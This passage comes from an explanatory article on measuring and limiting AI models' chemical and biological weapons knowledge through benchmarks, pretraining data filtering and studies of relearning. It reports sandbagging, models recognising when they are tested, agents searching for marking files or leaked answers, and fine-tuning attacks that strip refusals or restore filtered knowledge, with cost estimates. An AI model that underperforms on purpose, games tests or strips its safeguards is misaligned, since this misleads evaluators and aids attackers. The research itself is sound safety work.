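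Reflection AI ran each task on ten sequences, three times per model. GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every attempt at the first task. Beam passed 82.1 percent of the attempts it completed. The second task was much harder. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 46.2 percent, and Beam averaged 27.9 percent. Nobody made any DNA, so the tests can't show that a supplier would have accepted the orders or that the pieces would have joined. Ten sequences are also too few to generalize from.

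The table below shows the best score Reflection AI found among the 13 open-weight models. The expert figures for the first, third and fifth tests are comparison points that SecureBio describes as above the median or average expert.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory work) | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
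| WMDP, chemistry part | 408 | not given | 78.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA assembly plan | 10 | not given | 100% |
| ABC-Bench, screening task | 10 | not given | 46.2% |

### Getting a model's best performance

All these scores depend on how well the test draws out what a model can do, and trivial problems can lower them. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program treated those answers as missing until the company corrected for it. Unfamiliarity with the question format can also lower scores. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, but the models gained only about two percentage points on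 the 868-question test. They also tried putting 16 solved examples in the prompt, a standard way to get better answers.

The number of attempts matters more for difficult tasks. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at the screening task, Beam's average rose from 27.9 to 51.6 percent. The higher figure is more relevant for an attacker who can recognise a good attempt, since one who can't would get results closer to the lower figure.

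Refusals have the largest effect on scores. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on the screening task, the one OpenAI planned to launch and one without its safeguards. The launch version refused outright, while the one without safeguards set a new record. Outside testers therefore ask developers for versions that don't refuse, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

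Where no such version exists, testers can exclude refusals when calculating accuracy. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9 percent of the time, and excluding those cases raises its accuracy from 37.9 to 39.8 percent. This correction is imperfect because models refuse different questions, so their scores are based on different sets of questions. On the virology and pathogen tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers, so those scores may understate some models' knowledge.

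### Leaked questions and deliberate failure

Some scores are too high because of *leakage*, which means that the model's training data contained the test answers. Once a benchmark is public, websites can copy its questions, and the copies may end up in the next training corpus. Ordinary learning also raises scores, as when a model trains on a scientific paper and can then answer a question based on it, but leakage may teach the model only the answer to that question.

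Leakage doesn't explain the guessing problem in WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out, yet the model scored highest of the three that were given only the answer options. Leakage is harder to rule out in other cases, particularly for models whose developers don't publish their training data. Keeping questions private helps prevent leakage, but Li and colleagues object that private tests also keep outside researchers from studying and reducing the risks.

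Agents with web access can find leaked answers while taking a test. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding 11 such cases in BrowseComp, a test of web research unrelated to weapons. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

A score can also be too low because the model performs below its ability. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can do it selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. To do this, a model needs some way to recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and expects later models to get better at recognising tests but mention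 less often that they suspect one. He agrees with Anthropic that this ability hasn't distorted the results much so far.

In a milder example, Beam and Inkling 1T both searched their working environment during the DNA assembly task for files about how the test would be marked. They found nothing useful, and other models got perfect scores without searching. Still, an agent that looks for the marking scheme may be solving a different problem from the one the tester intended, and the tester can't tell this from the score alone.

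### From scores to decisions

Large developers publish frameworks that set capability *thresholds*, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones (CB-2). OpenAI has comparable levels for cyber attacks. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI decides this from automated benchmarks and expert assessment. In its *Safety overview* (2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

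No benchmark score corresponds to "can help someone make a weapon", so developers have to use judgement. They often ask whether the evidence rules out the danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic therefore applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, without having shown that the model could do this. Newspapers sometimes misread "cannot rule out", which describes the limits of the evidence, as a finding that the model is dangerous.

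The judgement becomes harder as models improve. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thought the less capable Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people without existing ability, but was unsure how much it might speed up experts' work.

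Developers also assess a model's risk by comparing it with other models. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that the chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 5 was no greater than that from Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Reflection AI relies mainly on comparison. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", even though Beam came first on the pathogen test. Its reasons were that other open-weight models can do much the same and that a small trial with human participants showed no advantage for Beam over one of those models.

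There is a sensible argument for comparing a new model with those already available, since holding it back achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable one. But each release then becomes part of the standard for the next. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, none will count as a material increase, though the total increase can still be large. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, provided someone can specify what evidence would show that a model has crossed it.

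In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to supply such criteria. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They propose that developers state in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the test covers and how much better a person must do with the model than with public tools. They also separate early warning signs from confirmed risk. The two differed in their own results, where models sometimes gave instructions that reviewers rated as equal to an expert's, but the trial confirmed a material benefit to users only for radiological weapons. They add that a review of developers' reports found none that fully met a common standard for chemical and biological testing.

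### What caused a high score

Even a perfect test would measure what a model can do, not where the ability came from. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's cyber skills likely came from general improvement rather than targeted training. That is plausible, and Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but a benchmark score can't confirm it.

Beam's high score on the pathogen test is weak evidence that attack descriptions in training data make a model more capable. Such descriptions may have remained in its corpus, since Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data but only plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. However, Beam also beat the expert figure on routine molecular biology, scoring 48.5 percent against 33, which suggests that ordinary biology texts and general reasoning account for a good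 part of its ability. It led the next four models on the pathogen test by at most one point, and Reflection AI doesn't claim to know what those models were trained on.

The 13 models differ in size, design, training data and later fine-tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. O'Brien and colleagues instead gave their models the same architecture and number of training tokens, and varied only which documents were left out of the training data.

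## What happens when dangerous topics are left out of the training data?

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of English web text, or about 410 million documents. The second used 50 billion tokens, half of them web text and the rest mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The researchers put more science than usual into the second stage so that models trained on unfiltered data would know enough biology for filtering to make a measurable difference to scores.

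### Leaving out one document in twelve

To decide what to remove, the researchers started with scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected on subjects close to the benchmark's biology questions. A language model extracted the specialised terms from about 15,000 of these papers and dropped those unrelated to biological risk, leaving 6,178. The *strong filter* deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36 percent in the second. The filtered models were then trained on some of the remaining documents twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

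The *weak filter* had the same first stage. In the second stage, a classifier checked each document that the word list had flagged. The classifier was a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise dangerous biology. The researchers deleted only the documents that the classifier also flagged, 4.96 percent of the total, and replaced them with documents it had cleared. Even the most computationally intensive version of the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required for training.

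The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two rows are the repaired versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25 percent. The other rows are standard tests of general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions that are hard to guess | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
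| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation of a scene) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

With the strong filter, the models scored at chance when they had to judge each answer on its own, but about ten points above chance when they could compare the options. Some of those ten points probably come from skill at multiple-choice tests, because even the 868 questions have a few clues in their options.

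Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA isn't good evidence that filtering helps, because the unfiltered model scored 51.9 percent on that test in another of the researchers' measurements. The filter that deleted less text appears to have removed more knowledge, judging by the 868 questions, but the 1.4-point difference between the two filters may also reflect variation between measurements. The drop of 8 to 12 points from the unfiltered model is much too large to explain this way.

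### Teaching the biology back

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by someone who has downloaded a filtered model and wants to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or two passes through the WMDP collection of papers. This was close to ideal training material because the collection includes papers that the question writers had used. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers repeated it four times with two fine-tuning methods.

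They report that the filtered models resisted tampering for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice version of the test and slightly worse when each answer was scored separately. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no biology attack. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

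Two passes through the papers may have achieved so little because the model saw the same wording both times. The unfiltered model had seen the same subjects described in many ways over hundreds of billions of tokens. Chang and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li found that spacing out repetitions and varying their wording make a large difference to what a model retains. If this explains the result, an attacker who rewrote the papers in many different ways would get further than O'Brien and colleagues did, but they didn't test this.

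Altering the filtered models' internal activity as they processed a question was surprisingly effective at raising their scores on the multiple-choice version, but scores didn't rise when each answer was scored separately. The researchers suspect that this attack led the models to use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions and recovered no biology knowledge, which would fit the difference between the two results.

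### With the book open

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The models took the test once without the abstracts and once with them.

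When given the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. So the filter had removed facts but left the models able to understand technical writing about them, an ability they evidently acquired from the rest of the corpus. Someone who already has the right document can therefore still use a filtered model to interpret it.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the answer was in the text they were given, so the two methods together covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage if the model is closed, because its developer could connect it to a database of dual-use biology for trusted users only.

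### Teaching false biology

Teaching a model false information might prevent misuse better than leaving the topic out, since an attacker would have to correct the false beliefs before teaching the truth. Researchers at Anthropic had already implanted false beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the WMDP papers, one with errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert and one thoroughly scrambled and filled with school-level terms from cell biology. They then added one version or the other to the final stage of training for a model whose training data had been through the strong filter.

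The false documents slightly slowed the models' relearning on one form of the test, but gave no convincing benefit overall. They often raised the models' scores on questions about real biology.

This seems odd, because a text with the facts corrupted can't teach those facts. The researchers think the fake papers still sounded enough like biology to make the models familiar with its vocabulary, which helped them exploit clues in the answer options. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models never formed a consistent false picture. The failure also shows that a model's score on a knowledge benchmark can rise when it has read nothing true about the subject.

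### A narrower target

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to filter more selectively, removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping ordinary chemistry and biology. They trained models in pairs, one on the full data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. They describe the model size only as medium and don't say what share of the text they removed.

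With filtering, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The summary of the work describes this as a reduction of 33 percent, which is easy to misread. Four-option questions give 25 percent to a model that knows nothing, so Chen and colleagues count only the part of the score above that:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

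The filtered model scored 2.9 percentage points lower, or about three more wrong answers in every hundred questions. It kept about 67 percent of the above-chance score. If each model either answered a question correctly without guessing or picked an answer at random, the unfiltered model would have answered about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and the filtered model about 8.

Each measurement has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are ordinary standard errors, the true drop is probably between about 2 and 4 points, so the effect is real but small. Performance didn't fall significantly on prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. Stricter filter settings did more damage, mostly to chemistry and biology, which suggests that the harmful and harmless parts of these subjects are hard to separate.

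### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of recognising harmful text. They scored each with a standard measure called F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

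No labelled documents were available to test the classifiers, so a language model wrote some. It produced harmless examples by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without safeguards produced harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The best classifier on these examples was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules about what counts as harmful, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94.

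Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model as the main filter and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The combination did worse than the small model alone. A model trained on the text the combination kept scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

The most likely reason, which Chen and colleagues also suggest, is that the synthetic examples were too unlike real web pages. Each example directly answered a single question and was either harmful or harmless throughout. A real web page may cover several subjects, or mention a sensitive detail once in a long, otherwise harmless article. A classifier can separate the synthetic examples almost perfectly and still classify pages like these poorly. The researchers add that harm may be hard to define in written instructions, and that a model trained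 on examples can learn distinctions nobody wrote down.

The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98 percent but a precision of only 44 percent on their own mixed test set, for an F1 of 0.61. Its F1 was far lower than that of either of Anthropic's classifiers, yet it removed much more knowledge because it missed very little relevant text. F1 treats the two kinds of error alike, but for someone who wants to keep knowledge out of a model, missing a relevant document is worse than deleting a harmless one.

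Accuracy still matters. Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers that each removed 20 percent of the text, and found that those with better scores on real papers and web pages also made better filters.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford had too little computing power to train models large enough for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they chose a harmless subject and tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology and the study of disease as medicine, but not public health or psychology. Their main series of models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

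The main question was whether to delete whole documents or individual words. Deleting every document with a medical word would have removed about 77 percent of the documents in the corpus. A document classifier flagged only 18 percent as medical, but just half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still leave medical passages in the rest.

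To label individual tokens for removal, the researchers used an interpretability tool to find features inside a larger model that respond to medical content, and marked the tokens that activated several of these features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

They tried two ways of acting on the results. The milder one leaves the text as it is but drops the medical tokens from the loss:

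L(θ) = − Σₜ₍ₙₒₜ ₘₑ𝒹ᵢ𝒸ₐₗ₎ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum now includes only positions where the token isn't medical. The model still receives medical tokens as input when it predicts what follows them, but it isn't trained to predict them. The stronger method also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a *compute slowdown*, where "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations in training:

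compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

A slowdown of 10 means that, in effect, nine-tenths of the training effort did nothing to improve the model's grasp of medicine. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, deleting documents caused a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000.

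These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters when training runs balance model size and data in the usual way. By that rule, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained without medical tokens did about as well as one with about 22 million. A 22-million-parameter model would be smaller than any in the main series, so the exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution.

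The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. Both filtered and unfiltered models get better at medical text as their size and compute increase, but the filtered ones improve more slowly, so the gap widens. This is encouraging for using filtering on large models, though the largest model here is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford note that the trend could reverse once models can learn from the few passages that a filter misses.

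The difference between 30 and 7,000 looks less dramatic when the models answer actual questions. The token method directly prevents models from predicting medical words, so a measure based on those predictions favours it. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models scored near chance whichever way the researchers had filtered the data. The token method lowered scores more on one of these sets and on a third, but it also slightly reduced performance in biology.

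The gap was wider again when models had to answer consumers' health questions in their own words. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times less frequent according to one passage of the paper, and up to 20 times according to another. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained without medical tokens answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Document filtering had a milder effect.

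Filtering out the medical text was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training rather than at the start. The forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured evidently doesn't erase a whole subject once a model has been trained on enough text about it.

### Can an ignorant model still refuse?

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a danger to avoid it. There is some evidence of this for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models made by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with a series of bad examples in the prompt.

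The result for knowledge was different. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It can't make finer distinctions, and small filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

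So the method of filtering affects other things besides the amount of knowledge removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities, and the contrast with toxic language is consistent with that.

### The field or the descriptions?

Together, the first two experiments may seem to show that broad filters work and narrow ones have little effect. The table puts their results on the same scale, and its last column uses the formula from Chen and colleagues.

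| Experiment and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, 868 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 7.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 11.9 | all |
| Chen and colleagues, weapons questions | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 33% |

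The broad filter lowered scores by roughly three to four times as many points as the narrow one. But the filters differ by only about ten percentage points on multiple-choice questions when the drop is measured as a share of each model's original score above chance. The Anthropic model started just 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by at most 8.7 points.

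A model with a low starting point also has fewer rare facts for a filter to remove. The experiment by Kandpal and colleagues showed that a filter can't remove rare facts a model would never have learned. If weapons documents contain rare details, the Anthropic model probably wouldn't have known many of them even without the filter, and the filter might have removed more from a stronger model.

A different problem with the broad result is that most of what the filter deleted had nothing to do with attacks. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model review about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. The model classified only about 11 percent as containing the kind of knowledge they were looking for, even though they had instructed it to say yes in borderline cases.

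Samples of the deleted text show that even the weak filter, with its extra check by the classifier, removed a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament. The most common deletions from the scientific papers were ordinary work in biomedicine, public health and virology.

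The filter probably also left some attack descriptions in place. The researchers took its terms from scientific papers and chose ones that rarely appear in general writing, so a thriller, a court report or a newspaper account of a poisoning could easily contain fewer than two of them. Because a classifier trained only on papers might miss other kinds of text, O'Brien and colleagues added papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exam questions to its training data. That helps with textbook material in other formats, but less with stories and news.

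The large drop therefore shows that a model trained on very little text about pathogens learns very little about them. This is useful to a developer, who may not care which documents were responsible. But it doesn't show whether the same model would have lost any knowledge if the researchers had removed every account of an attack and kept the virology journals. The medical experiment doesn't settle this either, because it removed a whole field and had no equivalent of an attack description. It does add evidence that a filter can remove a model's knowledge of one field and leave its knowledge of a neighbouring field mostly intact.

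Many of the deletions may have been unnecessary. In another run, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both stages of training, which returned many of the flagged web pages to the corpus. The model scored 35.3 percent on the 868 questions and 25.7 percent when each answer was scored separately, almost the same as with the word list alone. They also released a model trained with a much less sensitive setting of the classifier, which removed only 0.94 percent of the documents in the first stage. It isn't among the 11 models in their main tests, but anyone can download it and run the same questions. If its score were nearly as low as the others, about 3.9 million documents would account for most of the effect of deleting 35 million. Most of those 3.9 million would be scientific papers rather than accounts of attacks.

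### An experiment that would separate them

A clean test needs four corpora that differ in two respects, whether they contain attack descriptions and whether they contain ordinary writing about pathogens.

| | Attack descriptions kept | Attack descriptions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pathogen biology kept | A | B |
| Ordinary pathogen biology removed | C | D |

Researchers would train otherwise identical models on each and compare their scores:

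effect of descriptions when the field is present = score(A) − score(B)

effect of descriptions when the field is absent = score(C) − score(D)

effect of the field = score(A) − score(C)

The strong filter comes closest to comparing A with D, although it left some descriptions in. The Anthropic filter was meant to compare A with B, but it also removed an unknown amount of ordinary science.

The first of these differences matters most to a developer who wants to remove attack descriptions and keep the science. It would also help show whether models mostly repeat what they have read or mostly work things out. The second difference would show whether the descriptions can substitute for the scientific literature. If A and B scored alike but C scored well above D, the descriptions would contain useful knowledge that a model could also get from journals and textbooks.

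A corpus contains far more ordinary biology than attack descriptions, so removing the biology might do more damage simply because it removes more text. A fifth corpus could leave out a random sample of ordinary biology as long as the attack descriptions. Comparing a model trained on it with B would show which kind of text matters more per word.

The test questions should separate general principles from arbitrary details. Ruis and colleagues' work on where models' answers come from suggests that removing descriptions would hurt performance on details most, and a single average score could hide this. The models' baseline scores would also have to be well above chance, so that there is room for them to fall.

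Detecting a small effect would take several training runs on each corpus. On a test of 868 questions, a score near 43 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of questions alone, and two runs on the same data will also differ somewhat. A two-point difference between A and B would mean little with only one model of each kind. One full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. Five corpora with three runs each would need about 235,000 chip-hours, which is expensive for a university but modest for a large developer. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000.

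Labelling the attack descriptions might be harder than training the models. A paper on how a virus changes in the laboratory is meant as ordinary biology, but a reader could also learn from it how to cause harm. Reviewers would disagree about many such papers, and the result could depend on which ones they labelled as attack descriptions. One solution is to run the comparison with both a narrow and a broad definition and see whether the result changes.

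Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by using a harmless topic as a stand-in, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Stage magic might work, with explanations of particular tricks in place of attack descriptions and writing on mechanics, optics and attention as the surrounding field. Researchers could then publish the questions, the deleted documents and the models, and estimate how much the descriptions add without collecting real attacks.

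## Can a model regain or do without what was left out?

Filtering controls what a model learns before release, but not what happens afterwards. Someone who wants the missing knowledge could train the model further on the removed subject, give it the relevant documents along with a question, or rely on it to infer the missing facts from what it learned. Further training changes the weights, so it is mainly a concern for open-weight models. The other two methods also work on closed ones.

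### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Models trained on proteins instead of prose provide the most detailed figures on the resources needed to regain what was left out. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A *protein language model* learns to predict hidden letters in such strings. Biologists use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

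In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a standard protein database and some on versions without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries. They tested the models on filling in hidden letters, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

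The larger filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins in all three tests, with little or no loss on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins also grew with model size. On the mutation test, a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Rathi and Radford had found a similar widening gap for medical text.

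The average combines very different results for different virus families. One family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's drop on the hidden-letter test, probably because the unfiltered model predicted that family best, so its score there had the most room to fall. For some other families, filtering hardly changed the mutation scores.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences and recorded when each one matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for the hidden-letter test on a group of viral proteins that the models relearned relatively slowly. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The dollar figure for the largest model comes from the researchers, and the others apply the same rate to smaller amounts of computing.

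| Parameters | Computing needed to catch up (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

An attacker could undo the filter on the largest model for less than the price of a dinner for two. Every model caught up within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion it had trained on. Relearning presumably takes so little training because the model has already learned how proteins work in general and needs only the details of viral ones. The retrained models got slightly worse at other proteins, but by much less than they had improved on viral ones.

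Relearning takes more compute in larger models, even though they learn more from each update, because filtering also leaves them with more to relearn. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If relearning still took up to half a percent of the compute used in pretraining, restoring a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost up to $500,000, which might stop an individual but not a government. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small protein models, each trained only once.

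### The same sum for a language model

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They calculate that one run of the 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues takes about 10 chip-hours, which comes to $50 at $5 per hour. This treats the reported 17 hours on two chips as the total for four runs. If each run took that long, the cost would be about $170.

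The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Some attackers may also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted this attack to the end, so $50 may not be enough. Still, even ten times that amount would deter few serious attackers, who would find it harder to get the text.

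For proteins, the missing data is easy to collect, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Someone trying to restore a language model's knowledge of a real attack method would have to identify and collect the documents that describe it. Once they had those documents, they might do better to read them or paste them into a prompt.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers already rely on filtering for some biological models. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because they didn't want the public model to help anyone design viruses that harm people. For ESM3-open, a protein model, the developers removed sequences unique to viruses and those from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

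Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well Evo 2's filter holds up. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then measured how well each copy predicted 12 human-infecting viruses that it had not seen, using a quantity called perplexity:

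perplexity = exp(average loss per letter)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. The original Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83, the control 3.73 and the copy trained on human-infecting viruses 3.55. On the genomes it had trained on, that copy reached 2.16, so it had memorised far more than it had generalised. With only 12 test genomes, the copy's advantage over the control was not statistically significant.

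In a second test, the models had to pick out mutations that help the Covid virus, which none of them had seen in training, escape antibodies. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation, so guessing would score 0.5. The original and the control did no better than guessing. The copy trained on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, and a tool built for this task scored 0.8.

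The fine-tuning restored some ability, but not much. An attacker interested in that task would do better with the specialised tool. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what is possible, because limited computing power forced them to cut the length of DNA the model could consider at once from a million letters to 4,096. They also tested only the model's predictions, not its ability to write new sequences. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the result doesn't show what share of the lost ability came back.

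GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concludes in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filters of this kind slow or deter attackers but do not block them, because the weights and the missing data are both public. It also lists removing these safeguards among the tasks that language models can help with. If so, attackers' lack of fine-tuning skill will protect filtered models less each year.

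### An attacker with a million dollars

OpenAI studied a much better-equipped attacker before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a team with technical expertise, specialised biology data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Acting as that team, they first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and preserved its general abilities. They then trained it to solve biology tasks with a web browser, using material that included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry.

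The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's four main biology tests, by a single point. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data for that skill. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

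That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, which newer models have since overtaken, but it is much weaker evidence about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version to compare it with. The closest substitute was o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved the biology data. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology.

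Wallace and colleagues conclude that the halving had no substantial effect. This is the expected result for a subject as common as biology, given the earlier experiments on repetition. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, from training gpt-oss on more biology. That may be true of the halved material, but not necessarily of any knowledge that the other filter removed completely.

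### Making relearning slower

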